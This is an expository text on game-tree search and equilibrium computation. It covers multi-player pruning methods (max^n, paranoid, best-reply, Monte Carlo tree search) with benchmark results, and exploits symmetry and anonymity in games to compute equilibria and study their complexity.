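Backward induction has to visit every position in the tree, and most board games have too many positions for that. A program instead looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an *evaluation function*, a formula or neural network that estimates how well each player is doing. Safely skipping branches gives the program more time to look further ahead.

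### Alpha-beta search with two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single score describes each outcome. Suppose player 1 wants a high score, player 2 wants a low one, and each chooses left or right.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 5 |
| left | right | 9 |
| right | left | 1 |
| right | right | not examined |

If player 1 goes left, player 2 will choose 5 over 9. If player 1 goes right, player 2 can hold the score to 1 or less, whatever the last leaf contains. Player 1 should therefore go left, and the search can stop after three leaves. *Alpha-beta search* applies this reasoning throughout the tree. Alpha is the score player 1 has already secured, here 5, and beta is the score to which player 2 can already limit player 1. The search abandons a position as soon as its value can't fall between alpha and beta.

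The saving depends on the order of the search. If the search had started with player 1's move to the right, it would have needed all four leaves. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that with b moves at each of d levels, the best order reduces b^d leaves to about b^(d/2). For 30 moves at each of eight levels, this reduces 656 billion leaves to 1.6 million, so a program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. *Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant, 2003) gives an average of b^(3d/4), or 729 million leaves in this example. The number of leaves still grows exponentially with the number of levels, as we would expect for a problem that is PSPACE-hard in general.

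Korf (1991) proved in *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning* that any correct method that goes through the leaves in a fixed order, without returning to those it skipped, must examine every leaf that alpha-beta examines.

### Max^n and shallow pruning

With three or more players, each leaf needs a payoff for every player. Luckhardt and Irani's *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (1986) introduced *max^n* search, which applies backward induction to as much of the tree as the program can cover, with each player maximising their own payoff. If the search stops early and estimates payoffs with an evaluation function, it finds an equilibrium of the estimated game, which may not be an equilibrium of the real game.

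Luckhardt and Irani concluded that max^n can't skip branches without further assumptions. In a two-player zero-sum game, a leaf that is good for player 2 must be bad for player 1. With three players, a leaf can be good for players 1 and 2 at player 3's expense, so any unseen leaf might be the outcome. They could save work only by not calculating some of the payoffs at each leaf. In a three-player game of Nim, searched three moves deep, this reduced the number of calculations from 39 to 24.

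Korf showed that a search can skip branches if no player's payoff can fall below a known minimum and the sum of all the payoffs can't exceed a known maximum. Suppose the minimum is 0 and the maximum sum is 9. Player 1's first move leads to payoffs of (3, 3, 3). After player 1's second move, player 2's first option leads to (1, 7, 1). Player 2 can therefore get at least 7 there, which leaves at most 2 for player 1, who has already secured 3. The search can skip player 2's other options. This is *shallow pruning*, which compares what a player has secured with what the next player to move has secured.

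In the three-firm entry game, the lowest payoff is −1 and the highest sum is 3. If the search always tries entering first, shallow pruning skips only one of the eight leaves. If firm 1 stays out, firm 2 can earn 1 by entering. If firm 2 also stays out, firm 3 can earn 3 by entering. Since firm 1 gets at least −1, firm 2 can then get at most 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, which is no more than it earns by entering. The search can therefore skip profile 000.

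In the best case, shallow pruning reduces the number of branches per level from b to (1 + √(4b − 3))/2, which is about 5.9 when b is 30. On average, according to Korf, it makes no difference in deep trees. A branch can be skipped only if two players have secured the whole sum between them. Korf's argument rests on a conjecture, which he supported with experiments, that the payoffs passed up a random tree settle towards a fixed split in which everyone gets something. If three players have a third each, for example, any two of them have only two-thirds of the sum, so the branch can't be skipped.

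Even the best case is impossible in some games. Sturtevant points out that it requires some players' payoffs to fall to zero, but in a card game such as Spades, the player with the highest trump always wins at least one trick.

Some real games still allow far more pruning than random trees. Sturtevant and Korf (2000), in *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, tested 200 trees, each 15 levels deep, from the three-player card game Sergeant Major. Shallow pruning reduced the number of positions by a factor of about 100. So did *branch-and-bound pruning*, which can use the fact that players keep every trick they win. Combining the two reduced the number by a further factor of 19.

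### Why deep pruning gives wrong answers

Alpha-beta also uses *deep pruning*, which skips a branch because of what a player secured several moves earlier. This is safe with two players, but Korf gave a three-player example, again with payoffs that add up to at most 9, in which it leads to the wrong move.

Player 1's first move leads to (5, 2, 2). After player 1's second move, player 2 can either end the game at (6, 1, 2) or pass the choice to player 3. The search looks at player 3's options first, and the first one it finds is (2, 2, 5). Player 3 can therefore get at least 5, which leaves at most 4 for player 1. Player 1 has already secured 5, so it seems safe to skip player 3's other option. The table shows what happens for two possible values of that option.

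| Skipped option | Player 3 would choose | Player 2 would choose | Player 1 should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | (2, 2, 5) | (2, 2, 5) | first move, for (5, 2, 2) |
| (3, 0, 6) | (3, 0, 6) | (6, 1, 2) | second move, for (6, 1, 2) |

The skipped option is never the final outcome, but it can change player 2's decision. In the second case, player 2 would get nothing by leaving the choice to player 3, so player 2 ends the game at once and player 1 gets 6. A search that skipped the option would choose the first move, which gives player 1 only 5.

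This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Lowering player 1's score at one leaf can never raise player 1's score at an earlier position, so all values below 5 would lead to the same decision. With three players, a change that helps player 3 can lead player 2 to choose a move that also helps player 1. Korf proved that no method that visits the leaves in a fixed order can improve on shallow pruning in every max^n tree.

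### Pruning first and checking later

A search can prune more if it is allowed to return to branches it skipped. Sturtevant's *Last-Branch and Speculative Pruning Algorithms for Maxn* compares what all the players have secured instead of only two of them. Suppose the payoffs add up to at most 10, and three players who move one after another have secured 5, 3 and 2. An unseen option can become the outcome only if it gives each of them more than that, which is impossible because the total would exceed 10.

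The unseen option could still change player 2's decision, as in Korf's example. *Last-branch pruning* therefore skips it only if player 2 has no further moves to examine and player 2's best earlier option gives player 1 no more than player 1 has already secured. Player 2 will then choose either that earlier option or one from the current position. Any option there that player 2 prefers gives player 2 more than 3 and player 3 at least 2, so player 1 gets less than 5. Player 1 will avoid this part of the tree whichever option player 2 would choose.

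*Speculative pruning* skips the option without waiting for player 2's last move. It returns to the option only if one of player 2's later moves turns out to be better for both player 2 and player 1. Player 1 already has 5, so a later result of (6, 4, 0) would require returning to the option, but (4, 4, 2) would not.

In the best case, speculative pruning reduces the number of branches per level from b to about b^((n−1)/n) when b is large. For three players with ten moves each, the exact figure is about 5.4. Sturtevant tested it on 30 three-player games of Chinese Checkers, considering only the ten most promising moves at each turn. Pruning reduced the average number of positions examined when searching six moves ahead from 1.2 million to 100,000. With a limit of 500,000 positions, the average search depth rose from 11.1 to 12.1 cards in Hearts and from 11.1 to 15.4 in Spades, where the search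 wasn't limited by the number of cards left.

### When a player is indifferent

Max^n can give several answers for the same tree if a player has two equally good options. The other players' payoffs can differ greatly between these answers, though Luckhardt and Irani thought it didn't matter which option the search picked because each leads to an equilibrium.

Sturtevant gives an example from Hearts, in which players try to avoid points and whoever takes the queen of spades gets 13. Player 1 holds the ace of spades and the three of clubs, player 2 holds the king and queen of spades, and player 3 holds the eight and five of clubs. If player 1 leads the ace, player 2 can play the queen, and player 1 takes 13 points. If player 2 plays the king instead, player 3 ends up with the queen. Player 2 gets no points either way. A search that assumes player 2 will play the king wrongly treats the ace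 as a safe lead. The three of clubs is safe, because player 3 then takes the queen whatever player 2 does.

Sturtevant proved that if a player is wrong about how an opponent chooses between equal options, the error in the max^n value can be arbitrarily large. A cautious remedy is to assume that opponents always break ties against the player doing the search. This interferes with pruning, because the bounds show that an unseen option can't be better than the current one, but not that it can't be equally good. Another remedy is to examine the option an opponent would probably choose first, and keep it unless a later one is better.

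### Treating all opponents as one coalition

*Paranoid search* assumes that all opponents work together against the searching player. The game then has only two sides, so alpha-beta works in full, including deep pruning.

Suppose that n players have b moves at every turn and the search covers T rounds, in each of which everyone moves once. The full tree has b^(nT) leaves. To prove that player 1 can get at least a certain score, the search needs only one good move at each of player 1's turns, but it must check every combination of replies, which takes b^((n−1)T) leaves. To prove that player 1 can't get more, it must check all of player 1's moves against one good set of replies, which takes b^T leaves. One leaf belongs to both sets, so the smallest possible number of leaves is

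b^((n−1)T) + b^T − 1.

For the three-firm entry game, the minimum is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 of the 8 leaves. A search for firm 1 reaches this minimum if it first checks all four leaves where firm 1 stays out and earns 0. It then tries entering, finds at the first leaf that both rivals could also enter and cause firm 1 a loss of 1, and skips the other three leaves. With sixty firms, the minimum is 2^59 + 1 of 2^60 leaves. When everyone moves once and has two actions, even perfect pruning can skip only about half the leaves.

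Like a maxmin player, the search doesn't account for what the rivals would lose by punishing firm 1, so it has firm 1 stay out instead of entering and earning 1.

Sturtevant found similar mistakes in Hearts. In one deal, the natural line of play leaves player 3 with all 19 remaining points. Paranoid search instead predicts that player 2 will take the queen of spades, worth 13 points, just to make player 1 take 6. To avoid that risk, it would choose a play that gives player 1 a certain 5 points.

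Looking further ahead can make the problem worse, because the imaginary coalition gets more chances to cooperate. Schadd and Winands, in *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games*, cite an analysis of Rolit, a version of Othello for up to four players. With three players on a small board, the first two can't gain any points against a coalition, and the third can gain only one. A paranoid program that could search the whole game would rate a good opening move the same as a bad one.

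Paranoid search has often beaten max^n because it can look further ahead. Schadd and Winands found that it won 58% of 600 three-player games of Chinese Checkers against max^n, with a quarter of a second per move. Its win rate rose to 79% when both programs stored positions they had already searched and paranoid search also used better move ordering.

Card games gave a different result. Sturtevant compared paranoid search with max^n on 50 deals each of three-player Hearts and Spades, with all cards visible and the deals replayed in different seats. Paranoid search went about five cards deeper than max^n with speculative pruning in Hearts and seven deeper in Spades, but it took more penalty points in Hearts (8.99 per hand against 8.01) and scored slightly less in Spades (5.61 against 5.72). Without speculative pruning, max^n had only tied in Hearts and narrowly lost in Spades. Modeling opponents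 more realistically can therefore help more than searching deeper, although the difference in Spades is small for 50 deals.

### Letting only one opponent answer

*Best-reply search*, which Schadd and Winands proposed in 2011, lets only the opponent with the most damaging reply answer each of the searching player's moves. The other opponents skip their turn. If each of the n − 1 opponents has b moves, there are b(n − 1) replies to search instead of b^(n−1).

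The table compares the methods for four players with 30 moves each over two rounds.

| Search | Leaves before pruning | Fewest leaves with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid search | 6.6 × 10^11 | 7.3 × 10^8 |
| Best-reply search | 7.3 × 10^6 | 8,999 |

Max^n also starts from the full tree of 6.6 × 10^11 leaves. In best-reply search with a fixed number of rounds, the number of leaves does not grow exponentially with the number of players. One round with sixty firms has 2 × 2 × 59 = 236 leaves. The search is smaller because it leaves out every case in which two opponents act. Suppose that firms 2 and 3 in the entry game each receive a subsidy of 3 for entering, so both will enter whatever happens. Firm 1 would then lose 1 by entering, but best-reply search lets only one of the two respond and so predicts that firm 1 would make a profit of 1.

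Schadd and Winands tested the method in Chinese Checkers, Rolit and Focus, a game in which players capture stacked pieces. They gave the programs 0.25, 1 or 5 seconds per move and played at least 1,000 games for each setting, with the seats divided equally. The table shows the range of win rates for best-reply search, where 50% would mean equal strength.

| Game | Players | Wins against max^n | Wins against paranoid search |
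|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers | 3, 4 or 6 | 72–88% | 57–76% |
| Focus | 3 or 4 | 81–95% | 58–68% |
| Rolit | 3 or 4 | 64–69% | 29–58% |

In six-player Chinese Checkers with five seconds per move, paranoid and best-reply search both reached a depth of about five levels. Those levels included only one of the searching player's own moves in paranoid search, but three in best-reply search. Max^n was at a disadvantage in these tests because it didn't use speculative pruning, which needs tight bounds on payoffs that the evaluation functions lacked.

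Skipping turns can also produce positions that break the rules. This seems to do little harm in Chinese Checkers, where one missing move rarely changes much. In Rolit a single move can change the colour of many pieces, which may explain the weaker results. The method doesn't work at all in games like Hearts, because a player who skips a turn is left with too many cards. The method also misses opponents' moves that would help the searching player.

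Esser, Gras and colleagues, in *Improving Best-Reply Search*, avoided the illegal positions with a version called *BRS+*. The search still considers every reply by one opponent, but has the others each play the move that a quick ranking puts first. At one second per move in Four-Player Chess, BRS+ won 64% of games against max^n, 70% against paranoid search and 54% against the original best-reply search. When all four methods played in the same games with five seconds per move, BRS+ won 35%, paranoid search 25%, best-reply search 23% and max^n 17%.

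BRS+ depends heavily on the quick ranking. With a ranking that favoured captures of the searching player's pieces, it won 58% of games against a version whose ranking considered captures from all opponents. Baier and Kaisers later generalised BRS+ by adding three settings that control which opponent moves the search keeps. Their method outperformed BRS+, max^n and paranoid search in Chinese Checkers with three, four and six players.

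### Monte Carlo tree search

All these methods need a good evaluation function. *Monte Carlo tree search* can do without one by playing many games to the end, often with random moves, and recording the results. Each repetition has four steps:

1. Follow the most promising moves through the part of the tree built so far.
2. Add a new position.
3. Play the game out from there.
4. Update the average results of every position along the way.

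A common version of Monte Carlo tree search adds a bonus to each move's average result and tries the move with the highest total. The bonus is C × √(ln N / k), where N is the number of visits to the current position, k is the number of times the search has tried the move, and C is a constant. Rarely tried moves get a larger bonus, so the search still checks them occasionally. With several players, the search stores an average for each player and uses the average of the player whose turn it is, as in max^n. The tree grows unevenly because most of the search goes into the lines that look best.

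Nijssen and Winands note that Monte Carlo tree search can also compute mixed equilibria, unlike max^n, paranoid search and best-reply search, which always choose a definite move.

The method needs time to collect enough results. According to *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022), earlier studies found that best-reply and paranoid search did better in several games when computing time was short. A Monte Carlo version of paranoid search did worse than the max^n version in three-player Chinese Checkers. In *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, Nijssen and Winands found that best-reply search was generally the strongest of the alpha-beta methods in Chinese Checkers, Focus, Rolit and Blokus.

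### The newest comparison

Best-reply search ranked last among the main alternatives to Monte Carlo tree search in a larger study, *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026). The study tested the methods on eight games with three or four players, using 30 learned evaluation functions per game. Each method played alone against two or three max^n opponents, with ten seconds per move, for 2,700 or 3,600 matches per game.

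The study also introduced *Unbounded Max^n*, which has no fixed search depth. It repeatedly picks the line of play that currently looks best and extends it by one move. When the search ends, the "safe" version plays the move it explored most often, which makes it less vulnerable to a single misleading estimate.

A win counts as 100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100. Without draws, a method as strong as its opponents would win one in three games with three players, for an average score of about −33, and one in four games with four players, for an average of −50.

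| Method | Average score over eight games |
|---|---|
| Unbounded Max^n, safe version | −16.5 |
| Max^n limited to the six top-ranked moves | −30.4 |
| Unbounded Max^n, basic version | −31.1 |
| BRS+ | −32.6 |
| Max^n | −32.7 |
| Paranoid search | −33.5 |

The safe version came first or tied for first in seven of the eight games. The exception was Blokus, where paranoid search scored −37 and the safe version −45. The other methods have similar averages, but their relative performance varies widely from game to game. In a four-player version of Othello, for example, paranoid search and BRS+ both scored −81, while max^n scored −48.

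Cohen-Solal tested the original best-reply search on only five games, because the others would have needed new code to handle illegal positions. It averaged −39.2, behind BRS+ at −32.0 and max^n at −26.9 on the same games. It did badly in the two versions of Othello but was among the leaders in three versions of Hex, where players try to connect sides of the board. The setup may have favoured max^n and its relatives, since every opponent used max^n and the evaluation functions came from max^n-style self-play.

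Plain Monte Carlo tree search averaged −71.3 with its best setting. For technical reasons it couldn't evaluate positions in batches, but max^n without batches still scored −35.2. But Monte Carlo tree search got the best result of any method in a four-player version of the board game Amazons. Cohen-Solal infers that the learned evaluation functions for that game were poor, and recommends Monte Carlo tree search when no good evaluation function is available.

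Search time also affected the ranking. With one second per move instead of ten, max^n did better than both paranoid search and BRS+. Over such a short search, the extra depth the latter two gain doesn't make up for their unrealistic assumptions about the opponents.

Limiting max^n to the top-ranked moves improved its results in only three of the eight games. This shortcut can discard the best move, and the right number of moves to keep varied by game.

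### Alliances that come and go

These experiments measure how well programs play against other programs, which may not form alliances as people do. Suppose that firms 2 and 3 have agreed to enter whenever firm 1 does, accepting a loss to drive it out. Max^n assumes that each firm will follow its own interest, so it still predicts that firm 1 will earn 1 by entering. Best-reply search makes the same prediction because it never lets both firms respond. Paranoid search correctly selects staying out for firm 1, but it would select the same move if there were no agreement.

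Luckhardt and Irani showed that max^n can handle known, permanent alliances by treating each one as a single player whose payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs. In many games, though, players cooperate for a few moves and then compete with each other. Sturtevant's example is the television quiz *The Weakest Link*, in which contestants often vote out the strongest players once they become a threat.

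Some programs try to predict such changes from the state of the game. Esser and colleagues describe MP-Mix, which chooses its search method according to how far the leader is ahead of the player in second place. Another program, Comixer, considers several alliances that could form from the current position and combines the moves it finds for each.

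## Merging profiles that differ only by symmetry

If a firm's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many other firms enter, it doesn't matter which others enter. A search can then treat all profiles with the same number of entrants as one. Unlike pruning, this saves the same amount of work regardless of the search order.

### Counting entrants instead of listing profiles

When n players have two actions each, their 2^n profiles form n + 1 classes, one for each possible number of entrants. The eight profiles of the three-firm entry game form four classes, which contain 1, 3, 3 and 1 profiles. Sixty firms have more than 10^18 profiles but only 61 classes.

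With m actions, a class is a list of m counts that add up to n. We can draw such a list as a row of n dots, with m − 1 bars separating the players who chose different actions. Each list corresponds to one way of choosing which of the n + m − 1 symbols are bars, so the number of classes is

C(n + m − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Fifty players with five actions each have C(54, 4) = 316,251 classes, compared with about 9 × 10^34 profiles.

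If there are several kinds of player, such as large and small firms, we need a separate count for each kind, and the total number of classes is the product of the number of classes for each kind. The table shows this for thirty players with two actions each.

| Kinds of player | Classes |
|---|---|
| 1 kind with 30 players | 31 |
| 3 kinds with 10 players each | 1,331 |
| 6 kinds with 5 players each | 46,656 |
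| 15 kinds with 2 players each | 14,348,907 |
| 30 kinds with 1 player each | 1,073,741,824 |

In a *symmetric game*, all players have the same actions and the same payoff rule, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others took each action. If one profile is an equilibrium, so is every other profile in which the same number of players take each action. We therefore need to check only one profile for each set of counts.

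Suppose that 50 firms can enter a market, and that each entrant earns 41 − 2k, where k is the number of entrants, while firms that stay out earn 0. No entrant wants to leave if 41 − 2k is at least 0, which holds up to k = 20. No outsider wants to enter if 41 − 2(k + 1) is at most 0, which holds from k = 20 upwards. Checking the 51 possible values of k therefore shows that exactly 20 firms enter in equilibrium. The class of profiles with 20 entrants contains C(50, 20), or about 4.7 × 10^13, equilibria. They make up about 4% of all profiles, so sampling profiles uniformly at random would find an equilibrium about once in 24 attempts.

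Every symmetric game with two actions has a pure equilibrium, as Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008) explain in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*. When firms choose whether to enter, we can find one by starting with no entrants and adding firms one at a time until the next firm would not gain by entering. The latest entrant was willing to enter, so no entrant wants to leave either. If every firm is willing to enter when added, all of them entering is an equilibrium.

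Bisection is faster still. If the next firm would gain by entering at one count but not at some higher count, an equilibrium lies above the first count and no higher than the second. Testing the count halfway between them halves the range, so six comparisons are enough for fifty firms. With three actions, a symmetric game may have no pure equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Merging positions in a tree

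When firms move in turn, the game continues identically from any two positions with the same number of moves and the same number of entrants. After j moves there are only j + 1 such positions to distinguish, so the merged tree has 1 + 2 + … + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 nodes. Merging reduces the tree from 15 nodes to 10 for three firms, and from 2.3 × 10^18 to 1,891 for sixty. Programs for chess and similar games use the same idea when they store positions in a *transposition table*, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

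Backward induction works on the merged tree as it does on the full one. In the fifty-firm game, it makes 1,275 comparisons and finds that the first 20 firms enter and the rest stay out. The firms can have different payoff rules because only one firm moves at each level of the tree, but each firm's payoff must depend on how many others enter, not which ones.

Merging can lose equilibria if a player is indifferent between actions. Suppose three firms move in turn and each entrant earns 4 − 2k when k firms enter. If one rival has entered, firm 3 earns 0 whether it enters or not. It could enter if that rival is firm 2 and stay out if it is firm 1, and both choices would be best replies. The merged tree has a single position for "one rival has entered", so it can't represent this strategy.

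### Exact averages over counts

When players randomise independently, an exact average over all combinations of their actions is hard to compute in general. If only the number of entrants matters, we can compute the probability of each number instead. Start with no rivals, so that the probability of zero entrants is 1. Then add the rivals one at a time. If the next rival enters with probability p, the new probability of j entrants is

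(1 − p) × (old probability of j) + p × (old probability of j − 1).

Suppose that firm 1's two rivals in the three-firm game enter with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. Counting only the first rival, the probabilities of zero and one entrants are both 0.5. With the second rival included, the probabilities of zero, one and two entrants are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Entering therefore earns firm 1 an average of 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, the same as the sum over all combinations of the rivals' choices.

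The method takes about n^2 steps for n players. With 59 rivals, it calculates 1,829 probabilities, while the direct sum has 2^59 terms. Unlike the shortcut of adding up the entry probabilities, the method works for any payoff rule based on the number of entrants, including one with a sudden jump.

With more actions, the table needs an entry for every combination of counts. For 49 rivals with five actions each, the table has 292,825 entries, and filling it takes at most about 72 million multiplications. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou (2014) note in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* that the running time is polynomial for any fixed number of actions, so a computer can quickly check whether a proposed mixed profile is an equilibrium.

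### Anonymous games

In an *anonymous game*, players may have different payoff rules, but each player's payoff still depends only on their own action and how many others took each action. Firms with different costs in the same market are an example. With 50 players and two actions, a symmetric game takes 100 payoffs to describe and an anonymous game takes 5,000.

Brandt and colleagues warn that a short table alone does not make pure equilibria easy to find. One set of counts can stand for exponentially many profiles, and in an anonymous game only one of them might be an equilibrium. The search must therefore also find which action each player takes.

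The three-firm game with a subsidy of 3 for firm 1 and an extra cost of 2 for firm 3 is an anonymous game. For each possible number of entrants, we can list what each firm would accept.

| Entrants | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in | no, three firms insist on entering |
| 1 | in | in | either | no, two firms insist on entering |
| 2 | in | either | out | yes, if firm 2 enters |
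| 3 | in | out | out | no, two firms insist on staying out |

The only pure equilibrium is 110, although 101 and 011 have the same number of entrants. For fifty firms, this method checks 51 counts and builds a fifty-item list for each.

With more actions, the task is to match players to the available places so that everyone gets an action they would accept. Brandt and colleagues group the players by the set of actions they would accept, which gives at most 2^m − 1 groups for m actions, however many players there are. By Hall's theorem, a matching exists if no collection of these groups has more players than places that at least one of them would accept. For a fixed number of actions, the whole search takes polynomial time.

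They also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that pure equilibria are easier to find in symmetric games than in anonymous ones. For a fixed number of actions, circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can decide whether a symmetric game has a pure equilibrium. For anonymous games, the circuits also need gates that test whether more than a given number of inputs are true, even if there are only two different payoff rules. The difference is too small to matter on an ordinary computer, since both problems are easy.

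The problem becomes much harder if the number of actions grows with the number of players. Fifty players with fifty actions each still have about 5 × 10^28 classes. Brandt and colleagues proved that when the number of actions grows this way, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for both symmetric and anonymous games, provided that a short rule gives the payoffs.

The proof for anonymous games encodes information in the players' actions because it can't use their names. Each input of a logical circuit gets two actions, one for true and one for false, and the game has one spare action. If each pair has exactly one player choosing from it, the players' choices assign true or false to every input. As in the proof for circuit games, two players play matching pennies unless the choices give an assignment that makes the circuit output true. The winner depends on whether an even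 or odd number of players chose the spare action, so the loser can always win by switching to or from it.

### When everyone uses the same mixed strategy

Nash also proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) points out the special case that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same, possibly mixed, strategy.

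With two actions, the only unknown is the probability p of entering. We can compute the average gain from entering when everyone else enters with probability p, then use bisection to find a p at which this gain is zero. If the gain is never zero, it always has the same sign, so either everyone entering or everyone staying out is an equilibrium.

In the fifty-firm game, the average gain is 39 − 98p, so p = 39/98, or about 0.398. Exactly 20 firms then enter only about 11% of the time, and each firm earns 0 on average. At a pure equilibrium, the 20 entrants earn 1 each. A search limited to profiles in which everyone uses the same strategy would find only the mixed equilibrium and miss all 4.7 × 10^13 pure ones. In the three-firm game, it would find one of the seven equilibria.

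Counting classes doesn't require this restriction, even for mixed strategies. In the fifty-firm game, we can guess how many firms always enter, how many randomise and how many always stay out. There are 1,326 such guesses, compared with 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, if we specify the role of each firm. Suppose that *a* firms always enter and c firms randomise. Each firm that randomises must be indifferent, which requires all of them to enter with probability

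p = (39 − 2a)/(2(c − 1)).

This is a valid probability for 600 of the guesses, and each of these gives an equilibrium. Including the pure equilibria, the game has 601 classes of equilibrium. In other symmetric games, players who randomise over the same actions may use different probabilities, and the equations are harder to solve.

Symmetry helps little when a game has few players and many actions. With n players, a class contains at most n! profiles, so merging can shrink a three-player game by a factor of at most six. We can make any two-player game symmetric by having each player choose a strategy for both roles before a coin toss assigns them. An equilibrium of the new game yields an equilibrium of the original, so a fast algorithm for symmetric two-player games would solve all two-player games. The hard games that Deng and colleagues constructed in October 2026 are symmetric, and all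 their payoffs are 0 or 1.

### Mixed equilibria of anonymous games

When players have different payoff rules, there may be no equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. Each player's probabilities are then separate unknowns, even though each player affects the others only through the total counts. For a fixed number of actions, algorithms can find good approximate equilibria because many sets of individual probabilities lead to almost the same distribution of counts.

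In *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007), Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave the first *polynomial-time approximation scheme* for anonymous games with two actions. For any fixed error ε, such a scheme runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the exponent may grow as ε shrinks. Theirs takes about n^(O(1/ε^2)) steps. It works because some approximate equilibrium uses only probabilities that are whole multiples of about ε^2.

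Daskalakis later found that some approximate equilibrium has an even simpler form, in which either at most about 1/ε^3 players randomise or all the players who randomise use the same probability. He and Papadimitriou also extended the original scheme to any fixed number of actions.

The problem becomes hard if the allowed error shrinks fast enough as the number of players, n, grows. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) locates this change almost exactly for games with three actions. An algorithm by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart reaches an error of 1/n^a in polynomial time for any fixed *a* below 1. Liu proves that reaching an error of 1/n must take close to n^(log n) time if PPAD-ETH is true, which nearly matches the best known algorithms.

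With 100 players, an error of 1/n is 1% of the payoff range. Liu's theorem concerns growth as n increases, so it doesn't show that reaching 1% takes a long time in a particular game with 100 players.

Chen and colleagues proved in a 2014 paper that finding a mixed equilibrium of an anonymous game is PPAD-complete for seven or more actions, if the allowed error is exponentially small in the number of players. They had to make a game solve equations about particular players even though payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action. Incentives in their game force each of the main players to use two special actions with a total probability whose order of magnitude differs from player to player. How a player splits this total between the two actions stores a value. Each value can then be recovered separately from the distribution of counts, much as several digits can be read from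 one number.

This proof doesn't apply to larger errors because recovering the smallest values requires extreme precision. Liu reaches an error of 1/n by arranging the players' probabilities in a grid instead. With three actions, each player has two probabilities that can vary freely, one for the row and one for the column. About √N rows and √N columns are enough to distinguish N players, and the payoffs needed to pick out one player are much less extreme than if the players were in a single line. Liu also proved that two actions are enough for PPAD-completeness when the error is exponentially small.

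### Finding a game's symmetries

People usually know that a game is symmetric because they know the rule behind it. If the input is a payoff table, an algorithm has to look for the symmetries. The simplest test swaps two players' names throughout the table and checks whether the table stays the same. Testing only neighbouring players in the list is enough, because a series of such swaps can produce any order. For twenty players with two actions each, this takes 19 passes over a table of 21 million payoffs.

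This test assumes that the actions already have matching names. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers symmetries that may also rename actions. In matching pennies, for example, the players have opposite aims, but the game stays the same if we swap the players and also swap heads and tails for one of them.

Finding symmetries of this kind is closely related to *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Tewolde and colleagues turn a network into a two-player game by giving each player one action per node. The payoffs depend on whether the two players pick the same node, linked nodes or unlinked nodes. They give one player an extra action so that no symmetry can swap the players. Any symmetry of the game is then a way of renaming the nodes that preserves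 the network. They also turn a game into a network with nodes for players, actions and profiles, and label the links with payoffs.

Deciding whether two games are the same up to renaming provably has the same difficulty as graph isomorphism, up to polynomial factors. So does deciding whether a game has a symmetry that maps one player to another. Both results hold even for two-player zero-sum games.

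Graph isomorphism has no known polynomial-time algorithm, but researchers doubt that it is NP-complete, and known algorithms are much faster than trying every renaming. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, November 2026) presents an algorithm that takes n^(O(log n)) steps for networks with n nodes. In the previous bound, the exponent grew with the square of log n. For 1,024 nodes, ignoring constants, the new algorithm reduces the bound from 2^1000 steps to 2^100, while there are about 2^8769 possible renamings.

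Symmetries are easier to find in games with many players and few actions. Tewolde and colleagues give an algorithm that finds all symmetries in time exponential in the total number of actions. With two actions per player, this time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which is exponential in the number of players. The advantage disappears when the game is given by a short description instead of the full table. For graphical games, finding symmetries is at least as hard as finding the symmetries of a network, even with two actions per player.

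If circuits compute the payoffs, it can be hard even to check whether swapping two players changes the game. Suppose that everyone earns 1 if player A enters, player B stays out and the other players' actions make a logical formula true, and that everyone earns 0 otherwise. Swapping A and B then changes nothing exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

### Equilibria that respect symmetries

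Once we know some of a game's symmetries, we can put two actions in the same *orbit* if a symmetry maps one to the other. A profile respects the symmetries if it gives every action in an orbit the same probability. To find such a profile, we solve for one probability per orbit instead of one per action.

Tewolde and colleagues show that the search takes polynomial time if the number of orbits is fixed. They illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors for any number of players and actions. The actions form a circle, and a player wins against everyone who chose the next action and loses to everyone who chose the previous one. Rotations of the circle can take any action to any other, so there is only one orbit. The only profile that respects this symmetry has every player choose all actions with equal probability, so by Nash's theorem it is an equilibrium.

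A few symmetries don't make the worst case much easier. Finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is PPAD-complete, so it is about as hard as finding any equilibrium of a general game. For two-player zero-sum games, however, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry without finding the symmetries first. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2010) identified a class of symmetric graphical games in which computing a mixed equilibrium takes polynomial time, but finding a pure one is harder unless P equals NP.

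In some games, requiring a symmetric equilibrium makes the search harder. Suppose we add a new action to any symmetric two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. If exactly one player chooses the new action, both earn 2. If both choose it, each loses 10. One player choosing the new action and the other choosing any old action is an equilibrium, and finding it requires no search. But if both players must use the same strategy, they must randomise between the new action and the old ones, and their probabilities for the old actions must form an equilibrium of the original game. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

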